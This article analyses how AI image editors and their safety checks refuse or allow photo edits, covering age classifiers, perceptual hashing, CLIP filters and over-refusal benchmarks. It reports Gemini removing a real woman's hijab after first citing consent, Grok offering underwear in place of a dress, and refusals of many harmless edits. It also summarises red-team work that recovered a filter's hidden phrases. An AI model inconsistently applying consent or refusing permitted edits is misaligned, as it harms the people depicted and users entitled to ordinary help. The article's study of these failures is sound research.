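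| Item to remove | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijab | Removed | Removed | Refused at first, removed later |
| Sikh man's turban | Removed | No result reported | Refused at first, removed later |
| Nun's habit | Removed | No result reported | Removed |
| Dress | Refused | Refused | No result reported |

Gemini first responded that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent. When the Guardian asked it to make the woman look more "western", it removed her hijab, although nothing about consent had changed. Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, replied that it would not remove a real woman's hijab for any reason.

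ChatGPT justified the different treatment by saying that removing the dress would leave the woman's body bare, whereas the hijab edit changed only what she wore on her head. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". It refused to remove the dress but offered to replace it with underwear. These explanations may be unreliable, because a chatbot writes them after the decision and may lack information about which filter made it. But the results fit the argument in SmarterArticles' blog post *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) that these systems draw the line at skin.

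A rule based only on how much skin an image shows is too lax for people whose privacy or dignity depends on something else, such as wearing a hijab. The Guardian ran its tests after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that someone had edited to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The newspaper could not establish which software was used. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, told the Guardian that removing a veil may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful". Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* reports that a Muslim writer sued X after other users had Grok remove her hijab. Some of the pictures were also sexual, a kind of abuse for which Grok was already notorious.

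Image tools can do the same thing by accident. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with invented hair. The letter is not a published study, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports a similar problem with skin. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI edit of a workplace photo had smoothed away its signs, and tests by BBC Wales found that several tools removed visible differences. These pictures contain no nudity for a classifier to flag.

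The same line is too strict for a nursing mother who wants to brighten a photo, or for a patient who wants a clearer picture of a mole on her chest. Moving it can't fix both problems, since a lower threshold would stop more nursing mothers and still let every hijab removal through. A provider could add a rule against removing religious dress. That would protect the woman in Odoul's picture, but it would also stop someone who no longer wears a hijab from updating an old photo of herself. Whether her edit is acceptable depends on consent, as it does for the shop owner, and the system can't detect consent.

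### Selfies, grandparents, strangers and lookalikes

People who upload their own selfies consent to the edit, but nothing in a selfie proves that the uploader is the person in it. A woman who asks to see herself in a swimsuit therefore gets the same answer as a former boyfriend who uploads a selfie of her that he saved. OpenAI's 1980s prompt has the same weakness, which the company accepts because the result is usually harmless.

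OpenAI's rule requires explicit consent, which a dead person can't give, so it would forbid a man to repair a scratch on his late grandmother's portrait. Few relatives would mind the repair, though some might object if he made her dance in a music video. OpenAI faced a similar problem publicly in October 2025, when people were using Sora to recreate dead entertainers such as Fred Rogers and Robin Williams (MPR News, 2025). The company had allowed this while blocking living public figures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, it then decided that public figures and their families should control the use of their likeness. Family control would suit the grandmother's case too, but the provider of an image editor doesn't know who her family is, or whether the grandson's sister disagrees with him.

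A stranger in the background of a family's holiday photo may not know the photo exists. Under the literal rule, the family would need the stranger's consent to remove them, even though removal would give the stranger more privacy. If the family leaves the stranger in and asks to change only the sky, the stranger's face can also change slightly, because the generator redraws the whole picture. A more sensible rule would depend on what the edit does to each person, and would treat removing or blurring a stranger differently from putting them in handcuffs. OpenAI's combined check of photo and instruction could in principle make that distinction.

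A face-matching system can wrongly block a celebrity's lookalike even when it works as designed. If it mistakes him for a famous actor and the provider restricts edits of actors, the generator will refuse to edit his holiday selfie, and he can't easily prove who he is. That refusal is a classifier error, though it would be correct for the actor. Approving every edit of the lookalike's own face would also be unsafe. He could agree to a fake picture of his own arrest and then post it under the actor's name, harming the actor, who never agreed to it.

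## Photos of children and of adults who look young

Small children can't give meaningful consent to an edit, so their parents decide for them, but the person uploading the photo is often someone else. The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) describes a mother whose relatives used Grok to picture her toddlers riding the Polar Express, the train from a Christmas story. The relatives meant well, but she worried about what AI systems might later do with her children's faces. A safety check would have found toddlers on a train and no sign that their mother might object.

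Most edits of children's photos are also innocent, but in the worst case someone could use an image editor to turn a school photo into child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that such images harm the child again each time someone sees them. A provider might reasonably consider producing one such image 10,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a family edit. By Elkan's rule, it should then refuse any edit with about a 1 in 10,000 or higher chance of producing one.

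OpenAI's rules for 4o image generation were looser than its earlier ones. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argued that broad restrictions feel safe but undervalue small everyday benefits such as humour and connection. For people under 18, however, the team deliberately chose to "play it safe", which gives up some of those benefits, such as a brighter birthday photo.

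### OpenAI's age classifier

When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it banned all edits to uploaded images of photorealistic children. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier that gave each upload one of three labels:

- no photorealistic person
- photorealistic adult
- photorealistic child

OpenAI based this classifier on one it had built for Sora to detect people under 18, so the "child" label was meant to cover a 17-year-old at a graduation as well as a toddler. A cartoon of a child belonged under the first label because it doesn't look like a photograph.

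If a photo showed both an adult and a child, the classifier was supposed to label it "photorealistic child". A wedding photo that included a flower girl therefore fell under the ban, even if the user only wanted to straighten the groom's tie. OpenAI also tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as "child", and warned that it might mistake younger-looking adults for children.

The ban did not cover pictures made from text alone, so ChatGPT could draw a realistic but invented child as long as the picture followed the other safety rules. A father could get a picture of an imaginary girl blowing out her birthday candles, but he could not have ChatGPT brighten a photo of his own daughter doing the same.

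### What the test results show

OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people.

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person (adult or child) | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

With a recall of 0.97, the classifier found about 1,080 of the 1,113 child images and missed 33. Its precision of 0.80 means that 80 percent of its "child" labels were correct, so it applied the label about 1,350 times, and about 270 of those labels were wrong.

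The classifier did much worse on adults. It recognised about 713 of the 919 adult images and mislabelled the other 206. OpenAI did not publish how often each kind of image received each label (the full confusion matrix), so the 206 could include both adults labelled "child" and adults labelled "no photorealistic person".

If OpenAI calculated the top row of the table by combining the adult and child labels, a recall of 0.99 means that the classifier overlooked the person in only about 20 of the 2,033 images. Even if all 20 showed adults, it must have labelled the other 186 misclassified adults as children. It therefore mislabelled between about 20 and 22 percent of adults as children. The remaining 64 to 84 wrong "child" labels went to images without photorealistic people, such as drawings.

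OpenAI called its classifiers "highly accurate", which is fair for finding children but not for recognising adults. The classifier mislabelled about six adults as children for every child it missed. OpenAI's instruction to treat doubtful cases as children would produce such an imbalance, though the published figures don't show how much came from the tuning and how much from the difficulty of judging age.

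### A thousand family photos

More than half of the photorealistic people in OpenAI's test were children, but the share among real uploads may be much lower. Suppose 1,000 uploads show people and 100 of them include a child. At a recall of 0.97, the classifier correctly flags 97 of those 100. If it also mislabels 22 percent of the 900 photos of adults, it wrongly flags another 198, so only 97 of its 295 flags, or 33 percent, are correct. If it mislabels 20 percent of the adult photos, the lower estimate, 35 percent of its flags are correct.

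The result depends heavily on how many of the uploads show children:

| Uploads showing children | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 209 | 19% |
| 10% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 30% | 291 | 154 | 65% |
| 50% | 485 | 110 | 82% |

An app for family albums might be near the bottom of this table, and one for professional headshots near the top. Most of the same classifier's flags would be correct in the family album app and wrong in the headshot app.

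These numbers could overstate the problem. OpenAI did not say how it chose its test images, and if it included many young-looking adults to make the test hard, the error rate for ordinary adults would be lower. If that rate were 5 percent, 68 percent of the flags in the example with 100 children's photos would be correct. The errors would also mostly affect adults who look young. A system like this will rarely mistake a grey-haired man for a child, but it may repeatedly mistake a 19-year-old student for one, and most of her selfies could be refused.

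### The rule or a mistake about age?

Under the 2025 ban, all 295 flags in the main example would have led to refusals. The 97 refusals based on correct flags would have resulted from the ban itself, which was broad, and the other 198 would have been over-refusals caused by mistakes about age.

The two problems have different solutions. A perfect age classifier would have cleared all the adults and caught the three children the actual one missed, cutting refusals from 295 to 100. But a mother still couldn't have brightened a picture of her son. Lifting the ban would have helped both her and the adults mistaken for children, since their supposed age would no longer have blocked a harmless edit.

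Users can rarely tell which of the two has happened. Ashley (2025), in *personal image rejected as violating guidelines, but it's me in the photo*, complained that Adobe's image generator Firefly had rejected a photo of himself aged two, in pyjamas. He wanted a scene of a family opening Christmas presents. Someone replied that Firefly was particularly strict about children and that the word "toddler" in the prompt might have caused the rejection, but Ashley had also tried a prompt without that word. If Firefly refused because the photo showed a child, it identified the age correctly, even though the person in the photo was now an adult and was making the request himself.

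### What providers allow now

At the 2025 launch, OpenAI promised to consider whether it could safely allow edits of children's photos later. Its current usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, contain no general ban on such edits. OpenAI does prohibit sexualising or exploiting anyone under 18, and shaming minors for their bodies or appearance. A separate rule from July 2025 requires explicit consent for editing images of any real person. It has no special provision for children and doesn't specify whether a parent can consent for them.

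OpenAI loosened its rules for video more visibly. When it launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it restricted uploads of images with photorealistic people and set what it called "stringent safeguards and moderation thresholds" for content involving minors. By March 2026, Sora accepted such uploads from users who attested that they had consent, but OpenAI still applied stricter moderation to images of "kids and young-looking persons". An adult who looked young therefore faced tighter limits even if the system didn't judge her to be a child.

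For still images, OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but they include no rule on editing children's photos and no figures for an age classifier. The 2025 results therefore can't show how often the current system mistakes adults for children.

If OpenAI now applies only the narrower prohibitions, a mistake about age should block fewer edits than it did in 2025. Brightening a photo would be acceptable at any age. The mistake would matter for edits that are acceptable only for adults, such as putting someone in revealing swimwear, and could matter for jokes about weight. Jang cites "make this person heavier" as a request the model used to refuse unnecessarily, but the same edit could count as body shaming if the person is 14.

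The Polar Express pictures suggest that Grok allows some playful edits of children's photos, though one family's experience can't establish what xAI's rule is. The News International reports that xAI has sued a user for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok.

Apps built on another company's model may be stricter than the model's provider. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to attach a stable identifier for each user to image edits, which makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt access for the developer's whole organisation. A developer of a small photo app who fears losing access has a good reason to refuse all photos of children, even if OpenAI would accept them.

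### When the photo also shows bare skin

A wrong age estimate is more serious when a system combines it with a nudity check. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some CSAM detectors use one model to detect nudity and another to estimate age, and infer possible abuse from both results. Developers can build such a detector without training it on real abuse images, which are usually illegal to possess. But it misses abuse images where the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

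A filter that combines a check for children with a check for nudity can flag a harmless picture even when both checks are correct. A photo of a toddler in the bath shows a child and nudity, but it isn't CSAM. Both checks may be wrong about a photo of a young-looking woman in a bikini, who is an adult and isn't naked.

A user whose request is flagged in this way can lose access to their account as well as being refused the edit. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* (September 2025) reports that the company bans accounts that upload or request CSAM and reports every case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the US. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings for people who try to find abusive material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI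 also deletes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

At the same time, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier trained with NCMEC's help. OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. The classifier still makes mistakes. When fal, a platform that hosts image models, tried it, fal's reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

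The classifier's errors also varied by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal detected about 61.3 percent of CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. They suspect that competing classifiers have similar gaps, but they can't check because the developers don't publish results. None of these figures measures how often a system mistakes an adult for a child. OpenAI's 2025 figures for that mistake weren't broken down by race, so there could have been a similar gap that they didn't show.

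### When the user is under 18

ChatGPT also estimates its user's age, whatever the photo shows. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* explains that the product is not meant for children under 13 and that older minors need a parent's consent. In August 2026, the company began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI can place an account in this version based on the user's stated age, a verified age or a predicted age, and that the company admits its automated systems make mistakes.

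The user's age can affect whether an edit is allowed, even if everyone in the photo is clearly an adult. Since the launch of 4o image generation, OpenAI has tried to stop users it believes are under 18 from making some kinds of age-inappropriate images, and has given them extra protection from content about self-harm and extremism. A 30-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager might be unable to add gory wounds to a Halloween photo, although OpenAI generally allows fictional violence.

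According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults mistaken for minors can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, not the ID or selfie. But this verifies only the account holder's age. If a 40-year-old woman verifies her age and then uploads a photo of her 25-year-old sister, an image classifier could still mistake the sister for a child.

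## Images that resemble banned images

A safety system may refuse a photo because it resembles an image that the provider has banned. The resemblance can take four forms, and each needs its own technique to detect:

- The upload is the same file as a banned image, which a cryptographic hash reveals.
- It is a near-copy, such as a smaller or more compressed version, which a perceptual hash reveals.
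- It has a similar embedding, meaning that a model represents the two images with similar lists of numbers.
- It belongs to the same category, such as sexual content, which a classifier estimates.

Each form is looser than the one above it. An identical file is the banned image, but a photo in the same category may share only bare skin or blood with it. Cryptographic hashes are therefore the least likely to flag innocent photos, and classifiers are the most likely.

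### Identical files and near-copies

A cryptographic hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same string, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Companies use one such method, MD5, to find known CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). An innocent photo has practically no chance of matching by accident, but a banned photo stops matching as soon as someone resizes it or saves it in another format.

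A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it is computed from how the picture looks rather than how the file stores it. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), Facebook, now called Meta, gave away its own method, PDQ. According to *PDQ* (MatthewSH, 2026), the documentation for one version of the software, the program shrinks the image, converts it to shades of grey, blurs it and reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then describes the result as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the values of 256 broad patterns, which capture the layout but little fine detail. Each value above the median becomes a 1, and the others become 0.

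Suppose the hash of an upload differs from the hash of a banned image in 6 of 256 positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. Meta recommends counting two images as a match if the distance is 31 or less, so this upload matches, but a holiday photo at a distance of 120 does not.

If every bit were the result of a fair coin toss, two hashes would differ in 128 positions on average. The chance that they would differ in 31 or fewer is:

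[C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

Here C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 256. CSDN's *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF*, a copy of part of Meta's technical paper, explains that the figure for PDQ is slightly lower, about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, because nearly every PDQ hash has exactly 128 ones. Even at the higher rate, a provider that compared 4 billion images a week with a list of a million hashes would wait more than 50 billion billion years for an accidental match.

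### Why real photos collide more often

Hashes of real photos may be more alike than random hashes, because many photos have a bright sky above darker ground or a face near the middle, and people often take several pictures of the same scene. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) compared about 50 million random pairs of photos from Flickr. The PDQ hashes differed in 128 positions on average, and the distances varied almost exactly as much as they would if coin tosses had set each position. But the closest pair differed in only 10 positions, while the closest of 50 million pairs of random hashes would differ in about 84. McKeown and Buchanan had removed identical files but not near-copies, so this pair may have been two versions of the same photo.

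Plain pictures cause another kind of collision, because a perceptual hash records the broad layout of an image and these pictures have very little. In PDQ, every solid-coloured image gets a hash of 256 zeros, so a plain red square matches a plain blue one. PDQ therefore also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, and Meta recommends discarding the hash if the score is below 50.

Shorter hashes are more prone to false matches. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, used a 64-bit perceptual hash to find duplicates. Some very different pictures got hashes only one bit apart, including a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each on a uniform background. Horizontal stripes and products on white backgrounds also produced false matches. With random hashes, about 0.03 pairs this close would be expected among all 121 million images. So a shopkeeper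 who photographs shoes against a white wall is more likely to get a false match than someone with a picture of a crowded street, but only if the list of banned images includes one with a similar layout.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is one of the most widely used hashes for finding CSAM, but Microsoft has not fully disclosed how it works. Steinebach (2024) reconstructed the likely method in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The program shrinks the image to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures how brightness rises and falls across each square in four directions. It then compares images by the distance between the resulting sets of 144 numbers.

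Steinebach knew of no official threshold for a match, so the false-match rate depends on the threshold each company chooses. In a test on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, no photo matched a different one at a threshold of 200. At 225, 0.3 percent did, and at 500, 19.5 percent did. A higher threshold recognises more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Companies face the same trade-off with classifiers, except that a classifier is stricter at a lower threshold.

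In Steinebach's larger collection of 160,000 images, the closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo. The next closest seemed to come from a series taken within a short time. PhotoDNA can therefore match a harmless picture to a banned one taken moments earlier, but it is very unlikely to confuse two unrelated detailed photos.

### False matches in practice

The European Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. If that rate applied to each item scanned, Microsoft would expect less than one false match among the 21.3 billion items it processed in 2023 and 2024. It reported reversing decisions connected with 34 items. Some of these reversals may have had other causes, such as a harmless picture added to the list of banned images by mistake. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn all have analysts check their lists or matches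 to catch such mistakes.

Other companies have published error rates for their flags, and the results could hardly differ more:

| Company and year | Items flagged | Not confirmed by reviewers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 1,576 | 18 | 1.1% |
| Google, 2024 | 1,834 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 1,098,047 | 1,093,671 | 99.6% |

Google's figures come from services covered by EU rules on private communications. In a letter to a US senator, Amazon (2026) explained that its figures come from public web images it scanned before training its AI models. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a company spokesperson attributed the errors to an "over-inclusive threshold". Amazon had reported all the flagged images to NCMEC and later retracted the false reports.

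Amazon wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the billions of items it scanned, but real matches were so rare that there were still 250 false flags for every real one. Dropping a million harmless pictures from a training set does almost no damage, so Elkan's rule favours a very loose match there. The same setting would do much more harm in a photo editor, where each false match could leave someone without a picture and accused of a serious crime. Amazon has human reviewers verify hash matches in Amazon Photos, its photo storage service.

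### What image generators compare uploads with

OpenAI has documented hash checks for two kinds of images. Park (2024), its head of policy for the US and Canada, wrote to two senators that the company applied the hash filter from NCMEC's Take It Down programme to all image uploads, except those from exempt customers. Take It Down is for people who fear that someone will share a nude or sexual picture taken of them before they turned 18. Their device computes the hash, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone. This protects their privacy, but NCMEC can't look at the picture to confirm that it belongs on the list. If someone submitted an ordinary family photo, even a perfect hashing method would match later uploads of it.

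OpenAI also checks uploads for known CSAM using Safer, matching software from the US child-protection organisation Thorn. It compares them with a library vetted by Thorn and material flagged by OpenAI's own child safety team. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI reported 3,252 pieces of content to NCMEC. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says only that it "may use" hash matching or classifiers on Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

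Hash lists can also include more than known photographs of abuse. In its advice to developers, OpenAI mentions NCMEC lists of exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. Steinebach warns that a system built to find CSAM could search for any other content if someone replaced the list.

There seems to be no public evidence that any provider compares uploads with ordinary images it has refused. The closest documented practice is OpenAI's use of CSAM flagged by its own team. If a provider refuses the same beach photo twice, a much simpler explanation than matching is that the same classifier gave the photo a similar score both times.

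Hash matching can't find new abuse images, because nobody has put them on a list yet. OpenAI also runs uploads through a classifier, which in September 2025 came from Thorn. A photo of a child in the bath that matches no list can still get a high score from the classifier. Human experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse.

Accuracy claims for such classifiers are easy to misread. According to the European Commission, Thorn says its classifier can be 99 percent precise, which the Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. EDRi (2024), a European digital rights group, objected that the classifier missed one in five abusive images at a setting Thorn had advertised as 99.9 percent precise.

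Precision, the share of flagged items that are abusive, also differs from the false-positive rate. Microsoft identified about 2.7 abusive items per million in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a classifier that caught 80 percent of abuse and had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 1,000 harmless items per million and only about two abusive ones, so its precision would be 0.2 percent. An image editor may attract a higher proportion of abusive uploads than Microsoft's services do, which would raise the precision.

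### Similar embeddings

How similar two images' embeddings are depends on how developers trained the model that produces them. Some models, such as SSCD, are trained to recognise copies. SSCD turns each picture into 512 numbers. After removing the duplicates found with perceptual hashes, *MONET* used SSCD to find more, treating two images as copies if their cosine similarity was at least 0.75. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. This step removed another 5.22 million images, including crops and recoloured versions that the hashes had missed. It also wrongly treated two bar charts with the same design but unrelated data as copies. They scored 0.92 because SSCD largely ignores text.

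Other embeddings capture the subject of a picture. The best-documented safety filter that uses them is Stable Diffusion's CLIP-distance check. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the public code. Leu and colleagues later tested the filter for bias.

The filter's 17 concepts are embeddings of words or phrases, not of banned pictures. The comparison works because CLIP, an OpenAI model, represents images and text in the same way. The filter blocks a finished picture if, for at least one phrase *i*, the cosine similarity is too high:

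similarity(picture, phrase *i*) > threshold *i*

Three more phrases describe children. If the picture is close to any of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. A picture of a child in a paddling pool could therefore be blacked out when a similar picture of an adult would pass. This crudely applies Elkan's rule by treating a missed sexual image of a child as a worse error than a missed one of an adult.

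Stable Diffusion's developers had published the embeddings but not the phrases, to spare users from explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not screen for violence or gore.

The filter also had strange false positives. When Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the term "NSFW", so his face and the swimsuit together could push a picture over the threshold. This association came from CLIP's training, and nobody could have predicted it from the list of 17 forbidden phrases. Some abstract images were also close to those phrases.

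Large providers now rely more on classifiers trained on labelled images and, at OpenAI, on the safety reasoning model. But embeddings are still used as a component. For example, the European Commission describes a tool from the chat platform Discord that uses CLIP to detect both known and new CSAM.

### Characters, artists' styles and watermarks

Copyright adds another set of banned images, for which resemblance is harder to define. A painting in a well-known illustrator's style may share no figure, object or layout with anything the illustrator has made, so no hash would match. OpenAI's 2025 system card for 4o image generation describes a simpler approach, which is to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. This rule is broad enough to stop a man who wants his wedding photo redrawn in that style for his living room, even if the result would copy no existing work. At launch,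 OpenAI did allow the styles of studios, so users could turn family photos into scenes that looked like Studio Ghibli films.

Characters are easier to recognise because they have fixed features, but a photo can contain one by chance. If a provider blocks pictures of a cartoon mouse, a mother may be unable to brighten a photo of her son in a T-shirt with the mouse on it, because the generator would have to draw the mouse again. Google's developer interface for Gemini has a separate code for images stopped because of "recitation", Google's term for reproducing existing material. Developers can tell from the code that copying was the concern, but not which work the picture resembled.

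A watermark is a visible mark that often shows who owns a photo, and classifiers can detect it. *MONET* removed 2.70 million images that scored above 0.34 on one watermark detector, then another 0.66 million that only a second detector had flagged. It also found that most images from the photo sites Unsplash and Pexels had no watermark, so a missing mark doesn't show that a picture came from somewhere else. A visible mark doesn't show that the uploader lacks permission, either. A photographer who has lost her original file may want to remove her own watermark, and her request looks the same as one from someone who stole the photo.

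### Three test cases

Suppose a provider's list includes a famous album cover and a news photo of a terrorist attack. The photo is listed because the attackers used it as propaganda. A teacher uploads a cropped version of the news photo, a student uploads a parody of the album cover, and a family uploads a beach photo that isn't on any list. The table shows the likely result of each check.

| Check | Cropped news photo | Parody of the cover | Beach photo |
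|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | No match | No match | No match |
| PDQ | Probably no match | Match only if it reuses most of the cover | Almost certainly no match |
| Copy-detection embedding | Probably a match | Probably a match if it reuses the cover | Probably no match |
| Category classifier | May flag violence | Depends on the subject | May flag bare skin |

Cropping changes the position of everything in the frame. When McKeown and Buchanan trimmed 5 percent from each side of their photos, the PDQ hashes changed by 83 bits on average, far above the threshold of 31. An embedding trained to find copies handles cropping better. Facebook shares hashes of terrorist propaganda with other companies, but even a correct match would not establish that the teacher was spreading propaganda, since a newspaper or a history teacher may have good reason to use the same picture. Context matters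 much less for CSAM, because possessing it is usually illegal whatever the reason.

Whether the parody is flagged depends on how the student made it. If he keeps the original picture and changes only the words, both kinds of copy detector may flag it. *MONET* includes two quotation images with the same portrait but different text, which had an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and perceptual hashes only 4 bits apart. If he photographs his friends in the same poses on another street, a hash is unlikely to match, but an embedding that captures the subject might still place the two pictures close together. A good parody has to resemble the original, and many copyright laws make some allowance for that, but a filter that measures only resemblance is more likely to flag a parody the closer it is to the original.

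A photo of an empty beach is more likely to falsely match another image than a photo of a crowded one, because sky, sea and sand form the kind of horizontal bands that caused false matches with the 64-bit hash. A family in the picture adds detail, which makes a false match even less likely. But if the family are in swimwear, they also raise the photo's nudity score, so a classifier is much more likely than a hash to block the edit.

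## How often harmless edits are refused

OpenAI's 2026 system cards don't include an over-refusal rate, so the best evidence on photo edits comes from outside tests. The most detailed is EditSafetyBench, a set of test requests that Yang and colleagues used to compare image editors.

### What EditSafetyBench measured

The 660 images in EditSafetyBench come from UnsafeBench, a collection that sorts pictures into 11 risk categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm, and labels each one safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues took 30 safe and 30 unsafe images from every category. They paired each image with the same nine instructions, which made 5,940 requests:

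- Three neutral instructions asked for better image quality, natural brightness and contrast, or a better crop.
- Three protective instructions asked the system to make the picture suitable for a general audience, obscure harmful content, or blur private details.
- Three harmful instructions, which the paper prints only in redacted form, asked for unsafe content to be added, made prominent or made persuasive.

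The researchers sent all the requests to four systems. They used the companies' developer interfaces for Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image ("Gemini" below), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT") and Alibaba's Qwen image editor. The fourth, Qwen Local, was the openly available Qwen model, which they ran on their own hardware. They retried requests that failed because of temporary faults, which removed every technical error for Gemini and GPT. They recorded only whether a system returned an edited picture and did not assess the picture's quality.

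| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API | Qwen Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image, neutral edit | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe image, protective edit | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe image, harmful edit | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe image, neutral edit | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe image, protective edit | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe image, harmful edit | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

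The table shows the share of requests that produced no picture. Gemini refused 10.6 percent of requests to improve, brighten or crop a harmless picture, or about one in nine. GPT refused 6.8 percent, or about one in 15.

Those rates are surprisingly high given that the safe images were the ones in each category that scored lowest on OpenAI's public moderation tool, with an average of 0.0009 out of 1. GPT's refusals must therefore have come from checks that classify images differently from that tool.

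### Correcting the headline figures

The paper's headline over-refusal rates are even higher, at 14.0 percent for Gemini and 11.5 percent for GPT. These rates combine neutral edits of safe images with protective edits of all images, safe and unsafe. A third of the requests behind each rate therefore involve an unsafe image, for example a request to blur part of a violent scene. Such refusals may well be mistakes, but they don't show how often someone with a harmless photo would be refused.

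The safe-image rate is the average of the first two rows of the table. It is 10.9 percent for Gemini (from 10.6 and 11.2 percent) and 7.0 percent for GPT (from 6.8 and 7.2 percent).

Yang and colleagues also tested the same nine instructions on 200 everyday photos from MagicBrush, a dataset of real images for photo editing. Gemini refused 3.6 percent of these harmless edits and GPT refused 0.7 percent. The paper compares these results with its headline rates and labels both sets of images safe, but the headline rates include unsafe pictures.

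| System | Headline rate | Safe benchmark images only | Everyday photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.0% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT | 11.5% | 7.0% | 0.7% |

In a like-for-like comparison, Gemini's refusal rate for harmless edits is 7.3 percentage points lower on everyday photos than on benchmark images, rather than 10.4, and GPT's is 6.3 points lower, rather than 10.8. The paper's main point still holds, because Gemini was three times as likely to refuse a harmless edit of a benchmark image as one of an everyday photo, and GPT was ten times as likely.

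The refusal rates for everyday edits are based on few refusals. Gemini refused about 43 of 1,200 harmless requests (six for each of 200 photos), and GPT refused about eight. If the requests were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2.6 to 4.8 percent for Gemini and 0.3 to 1.3 percent for GPT. The real uncertainty is larger because each photo was used for six requests. At the measured rates, someone who edits 20 unrelated photos would have about a 52 percent chance of at least one refusal with Gemini and a 13 percent chance with GPT.

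### Harmless photos with risky-looking themes

Both sets of photos came with the same instructions, so the remaining gap must come from the pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute it to themes that overlap with the risk categories. A photo of a boxing match, a hospital ward or a street protest can be harmless and still closely resemble pictures that a provider wants to block.

Half of the benchmark images were AI-generated, unlike the everyday photos, but this probably explains little of the gap, since Gemini and GPT treated AI-generated and human-made images almost identically. Bare skin doesn't fully explain the gap either, since across all nine instructions Gemini allowed 65.2 percent of edits to safe images in the sexual category, slightly more than its 63.8 percent average for safe images.

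The labels "safe" and "unsafe" come from a research dataset, not Google's or OpenAI's current rules, so some of these refusals may result from a broad rule rather than a classifier error.

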